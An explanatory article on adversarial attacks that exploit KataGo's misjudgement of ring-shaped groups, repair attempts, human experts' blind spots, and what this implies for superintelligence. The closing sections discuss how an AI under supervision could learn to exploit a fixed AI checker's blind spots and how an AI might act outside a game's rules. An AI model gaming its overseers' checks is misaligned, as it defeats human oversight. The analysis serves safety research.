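**Training-compute robustness** is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an opponent that beats the program at a chosen rate, without using more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can measure it exactly, because an untried attack may need less computation, so each successful attack only sets an upper limit. For an opponent that wins half its games, that limit is at most the computation used to train the program itself, since a copy of the program would win half the time. An attack is therefore informative if it takes much less computation than that or wins much more often.

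**Inference-compute robustness** measures how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly the program overtook a copy of itself whose number of visits stayed fixed. The program is not robust in this sense if it needs more extra search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy.

### KataGo's training on rings

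In December 2022 Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He chose these positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. As Go players found other kinds of ring, he added more positions, and the share of games starting from them rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

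The method worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary lost all 400 test games against KataGo with search, and won only about 6 per cent against KataGo without search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

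Tseng and colleagues repeated the test against the strongest network from the end of 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They started from the May adversary and trained it further against a series of newer KataGo networks. This adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that KataGo's training had blocked many versions of the attack and left the adversary to rely on a narrower one.

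In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and by May the attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. The team then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536 by building a larger, oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training.

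Pelrine learned both attacks from the adversaries' games and tried them against the December 2023 network without computer help. The narrower attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He won with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The repair therefore made one version of the attack much harder for a person, but not another version that most players would consider almost identical.

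### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness in the December 2023 network, unrelated to rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, so that further training might lead to a different attack.

The new adversary exploits a sequence known as "sending two, returning one". KataGo has a single stone next to an empty point and adds a second stone there. The adversary captures both with one stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the position from before it added its second stone, and the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position to prevent endless loops. KataGo therefore cannot recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

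KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. A human could avoid the loss by connecting the stones instead.

This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, and was trained with only 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo. Its win rate fell sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine explains that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to work out what happens two moves later. He copied the attack successfully when KataGo used one visit, but failed when it used 256 or 512.

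The gift attack also did not work against the 2022 network or the transformer. But Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the resulting positions too. They may share the weakness, but the same moves may not lead them into those positions. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

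Wu's method depends on someone choosing the right positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to avoid this by training KataGo directly against the adversary. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The team then trained the adversary to beat the new defender. They completed nine rounds.

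With 256 visits, each defender soon beat the previous adversary more than 95 per cent of the time. The defenders also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. The final defender was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, so it was still clearly superhuman.

The ninth adversary nevertheless won 59 per cent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. The second built a very large inner group, while the ninth built a small diamond of stones that the defender enclosed in a square. Pelrine found these attacks about equally hard to stop, and a player who could stop one could almost certainly stop them all, but the defender had to learn each one separately. AlphaZero had a similar problem with fortresses, as training on some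 kinds of blocked position helped little with others.

The ninth adversary had an advantage over an outsider because it had trained against every earlier defender. For a fairer test, the team trained two more adversaries without using the intermediate versions. One tends to leave its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It also tends to lead KataGo to form bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. These joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can connect through the other.

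In an example game in *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, KataGo forms such joints on moves 24, 28 and 52, and they become part of a large ring by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, as a player normally should, and loses the whole ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

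This adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The other, which begins its games by passing several times, won 91 and 5 per cent. Both had stopped improving before the team ended their training. With enough search, the final defender was therefore much more resistant to new adversaries than the 2022 network had been. But the ninth adversary's results show that even much more search did not remove all of the defender's weaknesses.

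| Version of the program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins, per cent | Adversary's training computation, per cent of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrower ring attack | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
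| | | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| | | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| | | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo-joint attack | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| | | 4,096 | 4 | 5 |
| After nine rounds | Attack that begins with passes | 512 | 91 | 9 |
| | | 4,096 | 5 | 9 |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

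The last column includes the compute used to train the earlier adversary from which each adversary started. The first figure is 10 per cent instead of Wang and colleagues' 14 because Tseng and colleagues raised the estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's figure is as high as 467 per cent because the transformer itself took so little training. Training the adversary further against it took 409 GPU-days, or 73 per cent of the compute used to train the transformer.

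### What the repairs achieved

The repairs did much better against known attacks than against new ones. Over the nine rounds, the team used 5,114 GPU-days to train attacks and 282, about an eighteenth as much, to train KataGo to resist them. FAR AI calls this difference the one positive sign in the results, since a program trained against enough different attacks might eventually have no weaknesses left that an attacker has the computing power to find.

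This advantage helps little against an attacker who can keep adapting. The defender has to prepare for every version of the ring, because the attacker needs only one that still works. The attacker can also download the new network and train against that fixed copy for as long as necessary.

Attacks did become harder in some respects. Wang and colleagues estimated from their training curves that raising the win rate against the May 2023 network from 47 to 90 per cent at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days. The original adversary had reached 97 per cent against the unrepaired network with less than a quarter of that computation. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training on circular groups might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

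The larger ring is a reason to doubt that attacks will keep needing more computation. The adversary that used it needed 293 GPU-days of extra training to reach 75 per cent against a network that had trained on rings for almost a year longer. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the computation an attack needs depends heavily on which version the training happens to find. An adversary can train for hundreds of GPU-days on a poor plan when a better one exists. The two adversaries that never played the intermediate defenders may have had this problem.

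More search helped against all the attacks. It was a good defence against the gift attack and the two that stalled at 4,096 visits, but it was less effective against the strongest ring attacks. Against these, every repaired program needed a larger increase in search than it needed to overtake a copy of itself, so none was robust in the third sense. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the results, KataGo's developer points out that the bamboo-joint attack and the attack on the transformer still target rings. The gift attack is the only successful new attack in the study that does not.

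### Methods nobody has tested against the attack

All three repairs kept KataGo's basic training method. Tseng and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that trains a population of different players. In one such method, policy-space response oracles, researchers start with a few programs and calculate a mixture of them that no program in the population can exploit. They then train a new program to beat that mixture, add it to the population, and repeat.

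This is closer to ideal self-play than training against the latest version is. The new program learns to exploit fixed opponents, much as the cyclic adversary did, so training can reward it for surrounding a ring that the others evaluate as safe. Earlier players remain in the population, so later ones are less likely to lose the ability to beat them. The disadvantage is that every addition requires its own search for weaknesses, which took an average of 568 GPU-days per round in the nine-round experiment.

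Other methods aim at an equilibrium more directly. DeepNash, a DeepMind program, used one to learn Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Programs using counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy according to how much better other choices would have done, have beaten professional poker players, but Wang and colleagues note that the method has difficulty with very large games. Neither success shows that these methods would stop a Go program from misjudging circular groups.

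Finding attacks with less compute would help too, because training the attackers took almost all the compute used in the nine rounds. Latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs a network's activations directly, without finding a complete game that would produce the same disturbance. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the program while someone is attacking it. This would remove one of the main advantages the adversaries had in these experiments, a fixed opponent.

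### KataGo since May 2024

The last published test of the attack used KataGo's network from May 2024. Larger KataGo networks began to appear that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their attack software did not yet support them.

KataGo's training website lists several releases in 2025, including version 1.16.0 in April, which recorded new training data and supported boards of up to 50 by 50 lines. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, mainly fixed bugs and improved support for Mac computers, according to its release notes. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which play more strongly with the same amount of computation. This change alone is unlikely to remove the blind spot, given the evidence from 2024.

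Nobody has published evidence on whether the current KataGo resists a newly trained adversary. A player who copied the 2022 attack exactly would probably fail against the current version. An adversary trained against that version has a better chance, because every earlier repair tested against a newly trained adversary failed to stop a new form of the circular group.

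## How the blind spots of human experts compare

Human experts also have blind spots, although it seems that no human champion would lose a ring of stones while putting the chance of winning above 99 per cent, as a Go program can. Most of the evidence on human blind spots comes from chess, where ratings let psychologists measure how much a mistake hurts players of different strengths.

### Memory for real and random positions

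Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave two tasks to three players, ranging from a master to a novice. In one, the player copied a position that stayed in view. In the other, the player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Adriaan de Groot had used this memory task earlier, and masters and grandmasters in those experiments correctly replaced about 93 per cent of some 25 pieces. Chase and Simon used glances at the board and long pauses during recall to work out which pieces each player had taken in as a group, which psychologists call a chunk.

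When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage seemed to disappear, and psychology textbooks repeated this for many years. The evidence was weak because it came from a single master who was out of practice. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* corrected the claim by showing that strong players remember random positions better than weak players do, though the gap is much smaller than with real ones. Later experiments found that players recall a real position less well in mirror image, which suggests that they remember patterns on particular squares.

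So a master's advantage in remembering positions depends heavily on familiar patterns, much as a program's judgement depends on the positions that arise in its self-play games. But random positions only shrink the master's lead over a novice, whereas KataGo judges some rings of stones worse than a novice would. Remembering a position is also a different task from choosing a move in it.

### A good idea that hides a better one

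The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution stops someone from finding a better one. The psychologist Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After five puzzles that all needed the same method, more than 80 per cent of participants missed a shorter method on the next two. When he set a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the first five puzzles.

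Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They used a position with two forced wins. One was the smothered mate, a pattern every trained player knows, in which White sacrifices the queen to make a black rook block its own king's escape, then mates with a knight on move five. The other was less familiar and took only three moves. Players thought aloud and had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate all found it when they saw the position again with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one.

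To measure the effect, the researchers gave the altered position to weaker players as well.

| Players | Average rating | Found the short mate with the familiar one available, per cent | Found it with the familiar one removed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2,554 | 100 | not needed |
| International masters | 2,443 | 50 | 100 |
| Masters | 2,305 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate masters | 2,129 | 0 | 100 |
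| Class A | 1,895 | not tested | 63 |
| Class B | 1,677 | not tested | 13 |
| Class C | 1,506 | not tested | 0 |

When the smothered mate was available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did when it wasn't, and masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues put the loss at three standard deviations of playing strength, or about 600 rating points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.03 per game.

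The groups had between six and 11 players, and the candidate masters and Class C players both scored zero, so comparing them cannot show how large the loss was. A second experiment, which asked for the best move in five other positions, provides better evidence. All the experts solved the easiest one. On the other four, grandmasters and international masters together found the best move 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. Players in Classes A, B and C, without the distraction, scored 91, 66 and 47 per cent. The loss was again about 600 rating points, but it applies to finding one move in positions chosen to hide it and does not measure a player's results over whole games.

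The strongest players resisted the effect best. All six grandmasters solved the first problem, though the researchers' statistical model gave an average grandmaster only a 64 per cent chance, so the six may have been a little lucky. A third experiment tested 12 specialists in one opening. They first solved a position where the standard plan worked, then one where a bishop's new position ruled it out. In the third position the bishop was still in the way, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters saw this, but none of the other seven players did, although most mentioned the plan before rejecting it.

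In the first experiment, the players who failed looked for a shorter mate for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who found it. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains the failure using eye movements recorded from a new group of candidate masters. These players said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. On this account, the first idea directs a player's attention to whatever fits it, without the player noticing. A policy network has a similar effect on tree search when it gives most of the visits to a few favoured moves, but nobody has shown that the two processes work alike.

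Experts do sometimes look past a familiar idea. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one position the familiar move was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three others it was a blunder, and no expert chose it. An expert who announces mate in five instead of mate in three still wins, whereas KataGo's misplaced confidence during the ring attack loses it the game.

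### Kramnik's mate in one

World champions can also lose a game by missing a threat a beginner would see. On 27 November 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, had Black against the program Deep Fritz in the second game of their match in Bonn. Deep Fritz had just captured a rook on f8 with its knight. Its queen on e4 now threatened to checkmate Kramnik's king on h8 by moving to h7, where the knight would protect it. Moving the king to g8 would have led to a draw. Kramnik instead moved his queen to e3, offering to exchange queens, which would have let his pawns on the other side of the board win. Deep Fritz checkmated him on the next move.

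ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006) reports that Kramnik still had half an hour left when he overlooked the mate, and had thought about his move for a few minutes. In ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006), he says he first calculated the line five moves earlier, rechecked it after every move, and did not feel tired. He called the oversight "some kind of blackout". After playing the move, he calmly got up and took his cup to leave the stage. A grandmaster commentating on the game did not see the mate either, and began to discuss White's other options.

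Alexander Roshal, the editor of the Russian chess magazine *64*, thought Kramnik missed the mate because the knight was on an unusual square. A queen giving mate on h7 is usually supported by a knight on g5 or f6, and Roshal was sure that Kramnik would have seen either instantly. From f8 the knight protects h7 backwards, and Shahade (2006), in *Kramnik Misses Mate in One*, notes that backward knight moves are known to be hard to see. Roshal's explanation fits the evidence that players store patterns on particular squares, and the commentator's oversight supports it, but it is still a guess made after the event about a single move.

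Deep Fritz had not set a trap when Kramnik overlooked mate in one. Capturing the rook was its only good move, and its screen showed a forced draw. Even the shallowest search examines every legal reply, so a program like Deep Fritz could not have made the same mistake. Overlooking mate in one is as foreign to chess engines as losing a ring of stones is to human Go players.

### What an attack on a human would need

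These cases came from small experiments and a single afternoon's play. Wang and colleagues searched KataGo for weaknesses by training an adversary on about a million games against frozen copies of it. Nobody has searched a human champion this way, and a million one-hour games played without a break would take a person 114 years. Human champions may therefore look robust only because nobody can attack them this thoroughly. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that critics examine machines' results sceptically but judge them against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias it calls anthropofabulation.

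Research on vision comes closest to a test. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a network misclassify it, for instance by labelling a school bus as an ostrich. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also affect people. They could not optimise an image against a human brain, so they optimised it against several networks at once, after adding a stage that imitates the early processing of the human eye. When people were briefly shown the images, the changes influenced what they reported seeing. In one example, changes that made the networks label a cat as a dog had given it visibly doglike features.

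"Influence" is a weaker claim than "fool", the word in the paper's title. People also saw the images only briefly, so they had little chance to correct a first impression. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version the networks would favour more often than chance predicts, but typically felt they were guessing. This bias, which shows up only over many choices, is tiny compared with a network's confident switch from one label to another.

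Attacks designed for networks can affect people too, but these studies give no evidence that a champion has a blind spot as bad as KataGo's. They don't rule it out either, because the researchers attacked networks that stood in for people, and a direct attack would probably have done better. The ring adversary, for example, won very few games against programs it had not trained against, even though they share the weakness.

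### Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a strange mistake is not enough to show that a machine lacks an ability. He borrows psychology's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does and also depends on limits such as memory, eyesight or the answers it may give. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know that things fall, and to drop toys because they cannot yet control their hands. Accounting for such limits can also confirm a difference in competence. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract could not produce English, and it still failed to learn grammar.

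Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues did the first with an artificial eye. Zhou and Firestone did the second by having people choose from a network's own labels for patterns that look like visual noise but that the network labels as, say, a crossword puzzle. People agreed with the network more often than chance predicts. Other differences remain after such adjustments. Nine networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

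He mentions chess and Go only briefly, suggesting that machines' strange strategies may partly come from advantages such as calculating speed. His method is just as useful for studying their failures. The passing trick looks mostly superficial, because it depended on a scoring rule that people rarely use. The ring attack is harder to dismiss as superficial, because both players see the same board and follow the same rules, and KataGo examines far more positions than its opponent.

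Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn. This may be slightly overstated, since parts of KataGo's network respond to whether a ring is closed. But KataGo does not reliably assess whether the ring can survive, which in Firestone's terms is a gap in competence.

Freezing the program is also a limit on performance, and it affects the comparison between people and programs differently on each point.

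### Five points of comparison

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, could bring about a ring in almost every game he played against a KataGo bot. No amateur is known to have a plan that repeatedly beats a human champion, and the psychologists who trapped chess masters composed their positions in advance. This difference is well established in play so far. Part of it arises because KataGo was frozen. The adversary needed an unchanging opponent to find the plan, and a person who kept losing to the same plan would change their play. But freezing does not explain why KataGo loses the first game. A human champion would very probably save the ring even in that game, since Tseng and colleagues say that even novices easily learn the defence.

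KataGo's estimate of its chances often stays high until just before the capture, and people can be just as unaware of danger. Kramnik left his chair without concern. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* reports that when researchers told players about the shorter mate, one insisted that it must be a different problem. Twelve other experts also failed to foresee the effect, guessing that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the three-move mate when none did. The experts who avoided the three blunders are some evidence that people often check an attractive move for danger. But nobody has recorded a champion's confidence through a long trap like the ring, so it is not established that people and programs generally differ in sensing danger.

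KataGo lost most games to the ring attack even with 10 million visits per move. The evidence on whether more thinking time helps people is much thinner. Bilalić's players could have kept looking but stopped after a few seconds, and no experiment made them continue. Kramnik's repeated checks did not help him, perhaps because he kept checking the same line. A second look fixes some human errors but not others. Similarly, extra search defeats the gift attack but not the strongest ring attacks. The KataGo results are solid, but they do not establish that people would do better with more time.

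A human player can learn from a single loss, but a frozen network cannot, because it plays its next game with the same weights. A difference remains even when developers retrain the program. KataGo needed new training for each version of the ring, whereas Pelrine judged that a human who could stop one version could almost certainly stop them all. This is his judgement rather than the result of a controlled trial, but it fits how easily novices learn the defence.

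What human experts have learned can also mislead them. Players who had first seen the smothered mate took an average of 78 seconds to solve the position without it, compared with 37 seconds for a similar group that had never seen it. Eight of the 12 opening specialists failed in the third position, where the bishop stood on a square that they knew from experience normally rules out the plan.

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs trained by self-play also lose to ring attacks, which is well established and unrelated to freezing. Human experts share blind spots too. Every candidate master missed the three-move mate, and for generations Go professionals avoided early corner invasions that AlphaGo later showed to be good. In the chess experiments, the effect weakened as players got stronger, so a candidate master could have learned the better move from a grandmaster. Greater strength has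 not protected Go programs in the same way. One early KataGo network was harder to beat with a ring attack than its much stronger successors.

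## What the games can and cannot show about superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would surpass the best people in almost every field. One easy way to imagine it is as a human genius with more ability. Imagined this way, the AI would be better than the genius at everything the genius does well, and would find easy whatever ordinary people find easy. Its few weaknesses would be those of a genius, so subtle that only a near equal could exploit them.

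In a reply under the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, its author takes the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example of a real genius and doubts that he has any flaw a generally weak player could exploit. Even if Carlsen's mistakes followed a pattern people could understand, the author expects that only one of the world's top grandmasters could profit from it.

KataGo plays Go better than any human, yet it fails to save rings of stones that a novice would save, and amateurs have beaten it by exploiting this weakness. But KataGo plays only Go, so its failures do not directly show what a superintelligence would be like. There are three arguments for drawing a more general conclusion from the games.

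### Predicting the result but not the moves

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Vingean uncertainty after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty* presents the idea with Deep Blue as its example:

1. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making those moves.
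2. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well.
3. They therefore could not predict all its moves.
4. But they knew that it chose its moves in order to win, and that it was very good at this.
5. They could therefore predict the result of a game better than the moves that would lead to it.

If the same reasoning holds for a superintelligence, people may be unable to predict how it will succeed even when they can be confident that it will.

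A person can predict the outcome of a game better than the moves that lead to it. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both players, but you would bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose.

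Suppose you always give losing moves a tenth of the probability on your list, because you cannot tell them from good ones. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from that list, then has about a 1.5 per cent chance (0.9⁴⁰) of getting through 40 moves without playing a losing one. Deep Blue can usually tell which moves lose, so it will avoid them. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought was poor, the move probably is poor, whereas Deep Blue would have chosen it over the move you thought was best, and its search has probably found something you missed.

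Move 37 is a good example of an unforeseen method. The commentators who took it for an error would have done better to assume that the move had a purpose. But it does not support the stronger claim that people cannot understand a superior player's methods. Lee found a sound reply within about a quarter of an hour, and experts could soon explain what the stone was for. The argument is only about prediction, and people can often understand a good idea they could not have found themselves. The 262-move endgame win is a better example of play that remains unexplained even after people have seen all of it.

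*Vingean uncertainty* also acknowledges a limit to the argument. In a very simple, closed domain such as noughts and crosses, people may already know the best play, so a more intelligent player cannot surprise them with a better move.

In the ring attack, Kellin Pelrine could not have predicted most of KataGo's moves, but he could predict that it would fail to defend its ring of stones, and that was enough to win. The first premise rules out predicting every move of a stronger player, but not predicting a particular mistake.

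The other problem is assuming that a surprising move has a hidden reason. When KataGo played elsewhere while its ring was in danger, an observer who trusted its judgement would have concluded that the ring was safe. A beginner who counted liberties could have seen that it wasn't. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, the inference relies on believing in something like Deep Blue's "instrumental efficiency", roughly that nobody watching knows a better move than the one it chose. That belief is reasonable for KataGo in ordinary play but false when a ring is in danger, and a strong record alone does not show where a program has such exceptions.

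### High average ability and the worst case

The second argument is that being very good on average does not make a system robust in the worst case. Wang and colleagues define a program's exploitability as how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players would each score 0.5 on average. So for Go

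exploitability = score of the best possible opponent − 0.5

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, because nobody can find the best possible opponent, but any actual opponent's score gives a minimum. The ring adversary won about 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. If it played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

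An average can hide such a weakness. If KataGo met this adversary in one game out of 10,000, its average score would fall by only about 0.0001.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that high average ability always brings robustness. Wang and colleagues also argue that KataGo should have been unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human, while the language models of the time were still worse than people at many tasks. Go is a contest, so training should already penalize weaknesses that an opponent can use. KataGo also examines alternatives before it moves, and similar techniques had made other AI systems more robust. They conclude that if KataGo can still fail, a broad range of other systems probably can too.

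One objection is that every imperfect player loses to some strategy. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have had weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. The exploitability figure is also less remarkable than it looks. Human champions must also have an exploitability close to 0.5, because KataGo at full strength beats them almost every time on even terms.

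The ring attack is unusual because the winner is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack if someone had just trained a stronger player than KataGo, even at a fraction of the cost. They looked for non-transitivity instead because it is evidence of a specific weakness, whereas losing to a stronger player is not.

A more serious objection is that KataGo may not be representative. If its self-play training caused the blind spot, a system trained in another way might not share it. The result is therefore a reason to test other systems for similar weaknesses, but it gives little basis for estimating how many of them have one.

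### Whether the program has the same concepts as a human

The genius picture also assumes that a more capable AI would share our basic concepts. Some AI safety researchers defend a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world favours certain concepts so strongly that very different learners will arrive at them. Liberties and living groups are among the simplest concepts in Go. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* presents the ring attack as evidence against the hypothesis, although its author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors had learned these concepts properly.

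If David Wu's explanation of the ring error is right, KataGo learned a close substitute for the human concept of liberties. The substitute is easier to compute, and ordinary games did little to correct the difference.

One commenter called this "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis. Another thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and only lacked robustness. The post's author wanted to know whether KataGo had one or two faults that further training could remove, or so many that a new adversary could always find another. Later results fell between the two. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, but training against one kind of ring did not protect KataGo from the next kind.

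### Whether an exploitable program is superhuman

The post first described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved when its result with perfect play is known, which had never been true of full-sized Go. The author then retitled it, claiming instead that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones.

The author's main argument is that players win games by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the score does not depend on where the knowledge came from. A critic replied by imagining someone who queried a simulator of Carlsen millions of times, trained an adversary against it, and used what the adversary found to defeat the real Carlsen. The critic doubted that this person could claim to have beaten him.

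The author answered that nobody could memorise replies to every position, so the adversary would have to supply a general idea that a person could apply during a new game. If a human coach supplied that idea, everyone would call it a strategy. But the author accepted that if the discovery were that two bad opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke and make him play at random, using it would not count as beating him.

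The ring attack is much closer to a strategy, since Pelrine had to adapt it to each new game.

Even the researchers who found the attack use the word "superhuman" inconsistently. They used it without qualification in the title of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. A year later, *Beyond the Board* referred to "supposedly superhuman Go AIs" and, in the next sentence, to "far superhuman AI systems".

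KataGo is clearly superhuman in the sense that it should beat the strongest humans in ordinary play, but the ring attack shows that the versions Pelrine beat were not superhuman in the stricter sense that no human can ever win. The disagreement is largely about the definition, but it matters in practice because someone who reads that a program is superhuman may assume that it is safe from human opponents, although the evidence comes only from ordinary games.

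### Defeating a superintelligence through its blind spots

The third argument draws a hopeful conclusion from the ring attack:

1. A superintelligence would have blind spots, as KataGo does.
2. People could find one that mattered.
3. They could exploit it before the AI or its developers corrected it.
4. People could therefore defeat a superintelligence.

The first premise is plausible, although the evidence comes from a narrow group of programs. The second has less support than the amateurs' victories suggest, because players had used KataGo since 2019 but apparently learned a reliable plan for beating it only from the adversary's games.

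The adversary also had fixed copies of KataGo to practise on and could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. This let a weak player get around the limit described by *Vingean uncertainty*, because it could get a stronger player's likely moves from the network instead of working them out itself. People facing a superintelligence might have no copy to practise on, and a failed attempt could warn the AI or leave them unable to try again.

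They might be able to practise on a related system instead. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the ring attack, but that program's network and training were similar to KataGo's. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would share its blind spots with any system available for practice.

The failed repairs offer some support for the third premise. KataGo's developer trained it against the attack for a year, but a new version of the attack still worked. However, KataGo could not repair itself, study its losses, ask for help or refuse to play.

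In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if people cannot keep all its possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, but the novice can still be sure that it will not knock over the board. Pelrine could be just as sure of this when he played KataGo. People who found a superintelligence's weakness under the rules of a game could not assume that it would keep to those rules if it could act outside the game.

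Blind spots could also make people less safe. *Beyond the Board* calls the lack of robustness a critical challenge for AI, which would extend to AI systems used as safeguards. If developers use one AI to check another's work, the checker, like KataGo, may be very reliable on ordinary cases and still misjudge some unusual ones. Someone trying to get past it would need only one kind of case that it reliably gets wrong.

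The AI under supervision could find such a case even if nobody intended it to. If developers repeatedly train it to get good ratings from a fixed checker, they reward anything the checker rates too highly. The ring adversary learned from a fixed victim in a similar way. This worry requires fewer assumptions than the hope of defeating a superintelligence. An automated search against a fixed target is enough, and the Go experiments showed that one can succeed, whereas the hope depends on people finding a weakness under pressure.

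### How far general-purpose AI resembles a Go program

Scientific American asks whether the original attack was a one-off or revealed a weakness that other seemingly superhuman AI systems share. The most relevant comparison is with general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, but they differ from KataGo in several ways that weaken the analogy.

KataGo learned a single task from games against itself, so it could only come across ideas that those games produced. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which describes many tricks and mistakes. They can also reason in words, so they can take into account a written warning about rings, which KataGo cannot. A language model can also write down which stones it has already counted, which would prevent the kind of double counting that Wu suspects in KataGo. The model might still apply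 the warning incorrectly, but developers have a way to repair its mistakes that they don't have with KataGo.

Frozen weights are a smaller difference than they may seem. Wang and colleagues chose to attack a program with fixed weights because developers commonly deploy trained models that way. A language model can use new information within a conversation, but its weights usually stay the same between conversations, so an attacker with access to the model can still practise on it.

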